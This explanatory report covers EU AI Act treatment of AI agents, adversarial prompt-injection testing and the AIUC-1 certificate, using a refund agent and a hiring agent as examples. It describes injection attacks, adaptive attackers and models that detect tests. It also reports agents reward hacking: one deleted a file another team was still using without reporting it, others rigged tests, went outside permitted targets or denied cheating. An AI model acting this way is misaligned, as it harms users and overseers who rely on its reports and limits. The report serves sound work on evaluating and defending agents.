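The remaining standards may also be published with known faults. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional fast track. If a draft passes the comment stage, the two organizations can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version.

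The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the slow preparation of standards as one reason. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator, adds that the delay does not cover the transparency duties of providers whose systems deal directly with people.

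### The same technology in two legal classes

If the supplier sells its refund agent in the EU, the Act mainly requires it to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats a customer service agent that searches order histories and processes refunds as high-risk only if it becomes part of credit or insurance decisions. Otherwise, the supplier has no duty under Articles 9 to 15 to make the agent resist hostile emails or to log why it paid £400. Data protection law also applies, because the agent reads names, addresses and orders.

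Suppose the supplier connects the same model to a recruitment database and a calendar. The new agent reads CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails. Hiring is on the annex's list, so all the essential requirements will apply from December 2027.

Dividing the two this way is reasonable because a shop can usually recover from a few wrong refunds, while a person whom an agent unfairly screens out may never learn why. The essential requirements protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and the shop is mostly responsible for its own losses. But this means a shop can't use the Act to determine whether a refund agent is safe to connect to a payment account.

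An agent's risk class can also change after the sale. If the shop lets its refund agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent is arguably assessing creditworthiness. The shop would then become the provider of a high-risk system, because it changed the agent's purpose, and take on all of a provider's duties.

In that case, the amended Article 25, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires the original supplier to give the shop technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. However, a supplier is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Most suppliers will presumably say this in their contracts.

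A company selling a general-purpose agent platform has a harder choice because it can't predict what customers will build. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises it either to exclude high-risk uses, by contract and by technical means, or to design for the most strictly regulated use it can foresee. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may settle some of these cases. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, they cover "complex or agentic systems". The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

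### When a change requires a new assessment

The provider of the hiring agent assesses it before putting it on the market. The agent needs a new assessment if it later undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider specified and documented in advance.

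This addresses the shop's fifth failure, change after an update, more directly than a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate does. A provider could write into its first assessment that it will adopt new versions of the model if they pass specified tests for accuracy and bias. Without that plan, it might need to assess the agent again whenever the model's supplier releases a new version.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes three kinds of change. Choosing among documented tools or using information from the current session is ordinary behaviour if the provider foresaw and tested it. Retraining the model on data from its use could be a substantial modification if the provider had not planned for it. The difficult case is drift, in which the agent's behaviour changes gradually without a new release.

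Suppose the hiring agent keeps a memory between sessions. It records that recruiters rejected several candidates with career gaps, and over some months it begins ranking such candidates lower. Nobody has changed the model or its instructions, and the modification has no specific date. EU product law's test for substantial modification is designed for events such as software updates. The paper calls this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

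### Whether drifting agents are already unlawful

From this, the paper draws its most striking conclusion, that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently go on the EU market. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A provider may sell a high-risk system only if it can demonstrate that the system meets the essential requirements.
2. Its evidence describes the range of behaviour it examined at the time of the assessment.
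3. Some agents later move outside that range.
4. If the provider cannot detect and trace the movement, it cannot tell whether the agent has left the range.
5. It then cannot demonstrate that the agent still meets the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness, or that its own monitoring works.
6. So it may not put such an agent on the market.

The high-risk duties did not apply when the paper came out in April, and they won't until December 2027, so the word "currently" is wrong. The paper describes its conclusion as "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk", but notes elsewhere that the requirements bind systems placed on the market after the relevant dates. A company can sell a drifting hiring agent today without breaching these duties, though it still has to obey data protection law.

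The argument is much better as a forecast for December 2027. The first and fifth steps hold because the Act puts the burden of proof on the provider, so an agent might behave impeccably and still fail because nobody can show that it does.

The second step is open to challenge because a provider could assess a range wide enough to include some drift and document the limits in advance. By the paper's own account, nobody has settled whether movement within such limits counts as "foreseen". If it does, a provider could allow a good deal of drift without a new assessment.

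The fourth step depends on how often drift is untraceable. The paper's remedy is to save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with a baseline, and start a review when a measure crosses a threshold. This looks feasible for a single agent.

Suppose the hiring agent put forward 30% of applicants during the assessment and 27% in its fourth month. With 200 applicants that month, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. With 5,000 applicants, the standard error is about 0.65 points, and a three-point drop is very unlikely to be chance. The applicants may have changed rather than the agent, but the provider can check by running the old and new snapshots of the agent on the same saved CVs.

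This catches only what the provider thought to measure. For example, the overall rate could stay at 30% while candidates with career gaps did steadily worse. A provider also cannot test every possible sequence of tool calls in advance. An agent with k tools and n steps has up to kⁿ of them, so ten tools and six steps allow a million. For groups of agents, the paper reports that no suitable methods for evaluating drift have yet been published.

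The argument strongly supports keeping good records of a single agent, and it comes closer to implying a ban on groups of agents that remember and adapt. It does not show that high-risk agents as such are unlawful.

### The claim that standards cover two of five threats

The paper also claims that the standards substantively address only two of five categories of threat to agents. It credits the categories to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), but that survey uses six routes of attack and seven security risks. The five names match those in the survey by Chhabra and colleagues, so the paper appears to have cited the wrong survey. The examples below apply the categories to the hypothetical hiring agent.

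| Threat category | Example with the hiring agent | Coverage, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Hidden text in a CV tells the agent to rank it first | Addressed |
| Autonomous cyber-exploitation and tool abuse | The agent uses its email access to send out applicants' files | Apparently addressed, under privilege management |
| Multi-agent and protocol-level threats | A compromised scheduling agent sends false instructions to the ranking agent | Not addressed |
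| Interface and environment risks | A deceptive web page leads the agent to press the wrong button | Not addressed |
| Governance and autonomy concerns | The agent finds a way around a recruiter's review | Not addressed |

The paper's "two of five" figure for coverage is an informed guess about unfinished documents, which matters more than the wrong credit. Only the quality management draft was public when the paper was written. The other drafts were confidential, so the paper relied on their published scope and on what a standard for each article of the Act would logically have to contain. It gives no scoring method and no list of clauses.

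The categories also overlap, as Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge. Hidden text in a CV can lead to misuse of the email tool, and a permission that blocks the misuse defends against both. Their account of the fifth category is not entirely consistent, because they write in another passage that the drafts contain provisions on agents that evade oversight, which looks like a governance and autonomy concern.

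The paper is more useful when it names specific gaps: agents that delegate work to other agents, memory that builds up between sessions, and an agent that finds and connects to tools that weren't in its catalogue when the provider assessed the agent. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools, and the July amendment keeps that rule. When an agent picks a tool from a public registry mid-task, the provider has no such agreement with the tool's supplier.

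### How far the Act's broad duties can stretch

A defender of the Act can reply that these gaps are in the standards, not the law. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that "operate with varying levels of autonomy" and influence physical or virtual environments, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* agrees that an agent satisfies every part of it. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a provider that gives its agent more autonomy must provide more oversight. Article 15 covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's performance, and a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is making such an attempt.

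The paper interprets Article 15 to mean that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction. On this reading, the provider should instead give the agent a tool that cannot delete anything. The article never mentions agents or tools, but an authority or a court could interpret it the same way.

*Caging the Agents* made a similar argument about the American rule on health information. The reply to Hughes is stronger for the EU AI Act than for NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, because a provider that interprets its legal duties too leniently can be overruled.

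The refund agent is outside the AI Act's high-risk class, but an older and broader law, the EU's 2016 data protection regulation, may still apply to it. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance that applies the regulation to agents. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the authority adopted a rule of thumb that an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes actions affecting people. The refund agent does all three: it reads strangers' emails, opens customer records and makes payments.

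Under the AI Act, the provider is the first to interpret the rules, because it assesses itself. In April 2026 the EU's AI Office still called its views on agents "only preliminary". The draft classification guidelines, published a month later, will help providers decide whether an agent is high-risk. But a provider that already knows its hiring agent is high-risk needs to know how much drift counts as a substantial modification, and the paper found no official guidance on that.

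Articles 9 to 15 don't apply to the refund agent, so even a generous reading of them would not help. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software with a network connection, but according to the paper it may not cover an agent that the supplier runs as a web service. The paper finds no EU law that requires the provider of such an agent to show, before selling it, that normal use won't harm anyone. The shop would have to ask the supplier for evidence of how the agent behaves under attack, or test this itself.

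## Adversarial testing: what attack trials measure that audits do not

In adversarial testing, testers try to make a system break its rules and record how often they succeed. To find out whether a hostile email can make the refund agent pay, they have to send it hostile emails. A SOC 2 auditor who samples twenty-five refunds learns how the shop handled those customers, but the sample contains no evidence about attacks unless one of them was an attacker.

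### How an attack trial works

A trial needs a legitimate task, tools, hostile content and a criterion for success. For the refund agent, the task might be to answer an email about a cracked blender. The testers connect the agent to copies of the order database and the payment system, so no real money moves. In the email, they hide an instruction to refund a second order as well. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the payment tool for the second order. A program can check this from the tool calls. The agent's reply is less reliable evidence because it may mention only the blender.

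The testers then repeat the trial with the same email, because a model's output varies, and with other emails and tasks. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieved their goal. These two rates can differ widely. If testers try 100 emails against each of ten tasks, and exactly one email works on each task, the rate is 1% by attempt and 100% by task, and a supplier could truthfully quote either.

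Testers also have to check that the agent still does its job, because an agent that does nothing resists every attack. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models for the AI company Reflection, including its own model, Beam. Nemotron 3 Ultra finished only 22% of one set of tasks when nobody was attacking it. Its attack success rate was low partly because it wasn't acting at all.

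### Government tests and public competitions

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its staff tested the agents with AgentDojo, a free framework with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. The model was then among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest attack succeeded 11% of the time.

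The staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this particular model, using some of the office tasks and holding back others for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked with the travel, messaging and banking tools. The model was the same in both tests, so the earlier 11% result partly reflected how outdated the first attacks were.

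CAISI also picked five goals for an attacker, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On a single attempt, the attacks reached these goals 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. This average hides large differences between the goals. Mass theft of files seldom succeeded but would do great damage, while running a malicious program was easy to trigger and dangerous. The shop would likewise want separate figures for a wrong refund and a rude reply.

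*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that the security start-up Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK institute and several AI companies as sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, they had to make a medical clerk's assistant reveal another patient's records. The attempts produced more than 62,000 policy violations, a rate of about 3.4%, and every model eventually failed at every kind of behaviour tested. Attacks hidden in outside data, which are a risk for any agent that reads strangers' emails, succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

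*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up with 13 newer models and about 272,000 attempts. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that users could compare models this way before adopting one.

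The competition was easier for attackers than real life in one respect, since they could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew which tool call to target. The success rates are also not from a representative sample, because participants chose which scenarios to attack and a few skilled people found many of the successes. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages, since roughly similar numbers of people attacked most of the models.

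Dziemian and colleagues later replayed a selection of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. No attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A tester who tries only attacks known to work on weak models will therefore learn very little about a strong one.

### Current models against fixed and adaptive attacks

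These models are now old, and their successors do much better on the same tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that saved attacks from Gray Swan's competitions succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That result alone does not show that prompt injection is nearly solved.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios and an automated attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes and revise the attack after each failure. The attacker could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models they tested, resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after 320. This result is awkward for Google, which makes it more believable. Three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, resisted in one scenario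 each by the end.

The same three models had looked almost perfect in tests by Abdulhamid and colleagues, who used a single attack message that did not adapt to the model.

| Model | Fixed attack, 949 trials: success rate | Fixed attack, 560 trials: success rate | Adaptive attacker: scenarios broken within 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99 of 100 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99 of 100 |
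| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 95 of 100 |

The tests also differ in the attacker's goal. In the fixed trials, the attacker wanted something plainly harmful, such as having a security code forwarded to an outside address. In Google's scenarios, the attacker wanted an irrelevant but usually harmless tool call, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the agent was booking a tutor. A model may record the reading but refuse to forward the code. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous.

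They also switched off the filters that Google normally places around its models. In a smaller test with the filters on, a weaker attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. So the last column doesn't mean that 99% of attacks on a shop's agent would work. But the harmless-looking scenarios may be the more relevant ones for this agent, because it issues refunds all day, and a refund on one extra order looks much more like routine business than a stolen security code does.

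### What 5,000 trials without a failure can establish

Suppose the supplier tells the shop that its agent passed all 5,000 attack trials. If the trials are independent and the agent fails each one with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^5000. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 0.06% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because an agent with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of 5,000 trials.

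A failure rate of 0.06% would mean 600 failures in a million comparable uses, or £36,000 at £60 a refund. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 5,000 clean trials can't establish that.

Smaller tests establish much less. After 949 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, or roughly 3,000 failures in a million. After five such trials, it is 45%. Abdulhamid and colleagues write that 0.00% means "no observed successes in these episodes", not a failure rate of zero against other attacks.

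Even the 0.06% holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the agent's future use. That is a fair assumption for emails about cracked blenders, because customers don't search for a description that the agent mishandles. But an attacker can search for one by sending an email, waiting to see whether the refund arrives, and changing the wording if it doesn't. Once an email works, the attacker can send it again from fifty accounts or sell it to other people. The figure of 600 failures assumes that the agent's failure rate stays within the limit estimated from the test, but after someone finds an email that works, most of the hostile emails the shop receives may be copies of it.

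The trials may not be independent either. All 949 trials in the table used the same message template, planted in different places. If a model has learned to recognise that template, the results are closer to one trial repeated 949 times than to 949 separate pieces of evidence. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that such fixed tests create a false sense of security. Zou works at Gray Swan, which sells an alternative to fixed tests, but the table supports the argument.

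An attacker who can make many attempts doesn't have to be clever. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so the shop would probably lose money to one persistent attacker despite the low success rate per attempt. The shop could reduce the risk by passing an account to a clerk after two or three suspicious emails, though an attacker with many accounts would get around that.

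This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and it can be far off when they aren't. If each of CAISI's attempts had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would have succeeded almost every time, but the actual rate was 80%. Some goals were much easier to reach than others, and repeating an attack that hardly ever works doesn't help much. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. The shop should therefore ask a supplier how many attempts the attackers had for each task, and whether they could change the attack after seeing it fail.

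Reflection's report shows why success rates per attempt and per scenario both matter. Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. In the prompt injection scenarios, individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker could still succeed in most scenarios if it kept trying. Dziemian and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues both conclude that companies should add defences that do not rely on the model resisting attacks, such as fixed limits on what the agent can do.

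### Agents that cheat with no attacker present

An agent could pass all of these attack trials and still refund everyone who complains, because this failure can happen without an attack. Testing for it requires ordinary tasks that include a tempting shortcut.

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that meets the stated goal without doing the job properly, or crosses a line it shouldn't. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Similarly, an agent at the shop that had to clear a backlog of tickets could mark them all as resolved without resolving them.

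The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a rate of 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon.

When Kurakin and colleagues' attacker had the full 320 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted it in 10 of 100 scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 66. This gap is particularly useful to a buyer because a certificate for how Google manages its AI would look the same whichever model the supplier used. For the shop, gaps like these could determine whether a mistake happens rarely or every day.

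Small gaps on the tracker deserve less weight. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario, and never in the others, would score 0.8%. A few unlucky runs could easily reorder the models near the top, but they couldn't explain the difference between 8% and 63%.

The average also hides what triggers the cheating. One task in Gray Swan's reward hacking tests of Beam was a hacking exercise with a defined set of permitted targets. Beam stayed within them in all five runs when the exercise could be solved that way, but went outside them in four out of five runs when the only solution lay elsewhere. Five runs per condition is a very small sample, but *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, a small experiment with four models and an impossible sorting task, found similar behavior. Agents often rigged the tests to pass,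 even when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. If the shop's manager tells the agent to close every ticket within five minutes, and some tickets can't honestly be closed that fast, the agent's average score on the tracker may be much too optimistic.

The testers, or the shop, have to look at what the agent did, because asking it afterwards whether it cheated is not reliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026 and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

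Gray Swan sells both attack testing for agents and software that blocks attacks, so alarming results help its business. It also keeps its test scenarios private so that they don't end up in models' training data. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't easily judge whether a scenario was fair. Auditors have the opposite conflict of interest, because the company being audited pays them and wants a clean report.

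### When the result stops describing the agent

A model may detect that its behaviour is being tested, a problem that audits of paperwork don't have. For example, a customer database in which everyone is called John Smith can reveal that a scenario is artificial. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more trials of the same kind will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in its comments to NIST on agent security. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarises its recommendation that researchers develop methods to deal with such awareness in agents. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for instance by replaying real conversations, but it is hard to prove that a model did not detect the test.

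Realistic scenarios can also lead testers to underestimate an agent's vulnerability. Dziemian and colleagues built their coding scenarios partly from authentic transcripts, and these had the lowest attack success rate of their three settings, at 2.5%. They suspect that the transcripts resembled material from the models' safety training. If so, the models did well because the situation was familiar, and they might do worse in a business setting that their training did not cover.

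A trial's result also applies only to the configuration tested. In one set of trials, the fixed attack succeeded against the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B 32.5% of the time. When Abdulhamid and colleagues added a short paragraph telling the model to treat retrieved text as data, the rate fell to 5.2%. A developer at the shop who deleted such a paragraph while tidying the agent's instructions could undo most of that improvement without changing the model. For the same reason, a supplier can't treat a model's public score as a score for its own agent, which has different instructions, tools and permissions.

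Replacing an agent's model can make earlier attack results out of date. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their saved attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Newer versions often do better, as this one did, but the old figure was still wrong for the new model. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet also resisted old attacks much better than the previous version, but it was less resistant to new attacks written by CAISI's staff.

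A test result can become outdated even if the shop changes nothing. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios against each of three weaker Gemini models, with 150 attempts per scenario. When the attacker was Argon itself, it resisted in 87. A supplier that had tested with the weaker attackers could have reported a perfect score, which would have become outdated once criminals got access to a better model. Any certification based on such trials, including AIUC-1, has this problem, so an agent's certificate would need to record which attacker the testers used as well as which version of the agent they tested.

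## AIUC-1: a certificate written for AI agents

AIUC-1 combines an audit of a supplier's controls with repeated attack trials of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025 and issues the certificates. Hughes, who thinks agents need their own standard, mistakenly credits it in Resilient Cyber to an "AI Use Case Consortium". The mistake matters a little because it obscures the company's link to insurance. Underwriters take on or price insurance risk, and Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for agents together. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that it had raised $40 million by September 2026.

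In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reported in October that the AICPA, the body behind SOC 2, had partnered with AIUC on a review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the review as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined. The AICPA seems to be conceding that SOC 2 alone leaves something out, though its members also get a new service to sell.

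### Six domains and 51 requirements

AIUC sent the text of its 15 July 2026 release to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, along with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. That release has 51 requirements in force.

| Domain | Requirements | Example that matters to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data by task, role and context |
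| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test its resistance to prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for high-risk outputs specific to this agent |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs that help explain what the agent did |
| Society | 2 | None, since these cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so details may have changed since July. The January version had 49 items, according to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, and the two added since are aimed largely at coding agents. One requires safeguards against leaking passwords and keys, such as scanning generated code for them before the agent saves it. The other covers security flaws in the code an agent writes. For example, the agent might check that a software package exists before recommending it, and avoid instructions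 that install whatever version is newest, since people who installed LiteLLM that way in March got the malware.

A supplier doesn't have to meet all 51. The requirements depend on what the agent can do, such as generate text, speak or run automated tasks. The refund agent would have to meet the requirements on tool calls but presumably not the one on generated code. AIUC also makes some requirements optional, including a way for users to pause or stop the agent and a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review. A shop whose agent moves money would probably want both, so it should ask which optional requirements the supplier chose.

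The certificate lasts a year, and an outside party must test the agent at least every three months. If a supplier changes its model at a random time, the next scheduled test is about six weeks away on average, compared with six months if tests were yearly. In the shop's case, where the model changed in May after a test in March, the next test would be due in June.

Until then, the supplier has to check its own work. It must decide which changes need formal approval and name a person responsible for each. The standard's list of these changes includes a new model, a material change to the agent's main instructions, the removal of a guardrail, and anything else with a material effect, such as a 10% shift in evaluation results. The supplier then tests these changes before release. A rewritten tool description isn't on the list. Another requirement includes monitoring tool definitions for unauthorised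 changes, but only as an option.

### Restricting tool calls and testing them

AIUC-1 differs most clearly from a generic standard in two reliability requirements that cover tool calls. The first, "Restrict unsafe tool calls", requires safeguards that stop an agent from taking unauthorised actions, accessing restricted information or making decisions beyond its intended scope.

The standard lists three controls that a supplier should build:

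- Software that checks each tool call before it runs. It allows only approved functions and approved servers, and validates the details of the call.
- Rate limits and transaction caps for tools the agent uses on its own.
- Monitoring and logs of every tool call, including attempts to go beyond the agent's scope.

It lists two more that a supplier may add: human approval for sensitive operations, and a periodic review of how the agent uses its tools.

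For the refund agent, the first control could be a list of two permitted tools, one for looking up orders and one for refunds, plus a check that the refund is no larger than the price. The second could be a limit of £500 a day. AIUC also uses an unauthorised refund as an example for the Financial Stability Board, and names the evidence an assessor would want from the supplier: the configuration that authorises and validates tool calls, the settings for the limits, and records of actual calls. If the supplier had chosen the optional human approval, it would show that too.

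This largely answers Koch and Wellbrock's complaint that official documents never specify where software should block a bad action. AIUC-1 puts the block between the model's request and the tool. An AIUC-1 auditor, unlike a SOC 2 auditor, has a reason to ask for a refund limit even if the supplier never listed one. But the standard doesn't say how low the limit must be, so £1 million a day would still count.

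The second requirement, "Third-party testing of tool calls", requires the supplier to have outside experts test the agent at least every three months by trying to make it break those limits. The supplier should keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence, the scope of the tests, the results, and what it did about them. In AIUC's refund example, the assessor tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. A tester might write as one customer and try to get a refund on another customer's order.

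The testers base their scope and methods on a risk taxonomy, the supplier's own list of what could go wrong and how badly. AIUC-1 therefore shares a weakness with ISO/IEC 27001, because both depend on the supplier to identify the risks. If the supplier never considered that an agent might refund everyone who complains, the testers may not look for it, and each refund could pass every check on the tool call.

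The published requirements also contain no pass mark. They set no maximum attack success rate, no minimum number of attempts, and no rule that attackers must be able to adapt after a failure. The trials by Kurakin and colleagues showed that those choices can move a result from nearly perfect to very poor. AIUC reviews the results before it issues a certificate, so it presumably applies some threshold, but a buyer can't find it in the standard.

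### Who audits, who tests and who certifies

The supplier picks an auditor from those AIUC has accredited, the first of which was Schellman. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the auditor assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which would be familiar to anyone who has been through an ISO audit. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, then reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate.

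So the "third party" that tests the tool calls is usually AIUC, which is independent of the supplier but not of the certificate.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that no higher body accredits the scheme. SOC 2 has the AICPA, and ISO/IEC 42001 has accredited certification bodies, but AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority. Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance since the days of SAS 70, also sees two SOC 2 problems carry over. Suppliers still choose their own auditors, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient.

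The supplier also chooses which agent to submit for certification, and with which tools and data. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which gives the supplier more freedom in that choice. The July requirements contain no definition either, although AIUC proposed one for the Financial Stability Board's glossary that same month. A supplier with a low-risk agent that answers questions and a riskier one that issues refunds could have only the first certified and then display the badge on a page advertising both.

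AIUC acknowledges another limit, telling the Board that certificates held by a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled where a customer runs it. For example, if a supplier's agent is certified with a refund cap and a shop raises the cap to clear a Christmas backlog, the shop is running a less safe agent than the one that was certified.

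### ElevenLabs and UiPath

ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and voice agents, obtained a certificate and an insurance policy in early 2026. Its certification involved 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. UiPath, which sells office automation software, was certified in March, with Schellman as its auditor. Its certification covered "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios", according to a quotation in AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous reference page.

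These are more informative than a SOC 2 badge because testers attacked the agents. However, neither company appears to have published a pass rate, the number of failures, or a full list of the agents, tools and model versions tested. A reader can't tell whether ElevenLabs passed all 5,835 tests the first time or failed, say, 600, fixed the causes and then passed. Either result would be respectable, but an agent that passed the first time is rather different from one that needed fixes.

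If the 5,835 tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. Even if ElevenLabs passed them all, 417 independent tests without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that a category's failure rate is below roughly 0.7% for attacks like those tested. The total is also a poor guide to what the testers tried. AIUC-1's harmful outputs include angry replies and offensive content as well as deception, so a test for rudeness counts as much as a test for a wrong payment.

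A buyer also cannot compare the two figures. A scenario might involve one attempt or fifty, so 2,000 scenarios could be more work than 5,835 tests. When Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI for auditors, announced its own certificate in May, it referred even more vaguely to "thousands of adversarial scenarios".

The announcements are partly advertising. UiPath has the first certificate in enterprise automation, ElevenLabs the first in voice AI, Fieldguide the first for an audit and advisory platform, and KPMG the first among the Big Four accounting firms. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that BlackLine became the first "agentic financial operations platform" to qualify in November. For the shop, the most relevant company on AI Era's list is probably Intercom, whose certified agent, Fin, answers customers.

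### Why an insurer might test well

An auditor who passes a weak agent may lose some reputation, but the customers bear most of the loss. An insurer that covers the agent has to pay when it fails. If the insurer's tests are too lenient, it charges too little and loses money, so it has a reason to find out how often the agent fails.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this case about the companies that build the most advanced models. It argues that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that under compulsory liability insurance, insurers would instead assess the risk with their own capital at stake.

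Shipping shows how much force insurance can have. Nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to carry cover for spills and collisions. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to this cover, they could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Neely writes that "the premium becomes the audit" and expects insurance to have a similar effect on AI agents.

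The argument is good in principle. An insurer can also use details that a badge leaves out, such as how large a refund the agent can issue and how quickly someone would notice a mistake. How well the argument applies to AIUC-1 depends on who pays for a failure and how much they pay.

### Where the insurance argument weakens

A certified agent may have no insurance. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) describes insurance as something that "can be paired" with AIUC-1. The tanker example works because ports turn away uninsured ships, but a supplier can show buyers an AIUC-1 certificate even if no insurer covers its agent.

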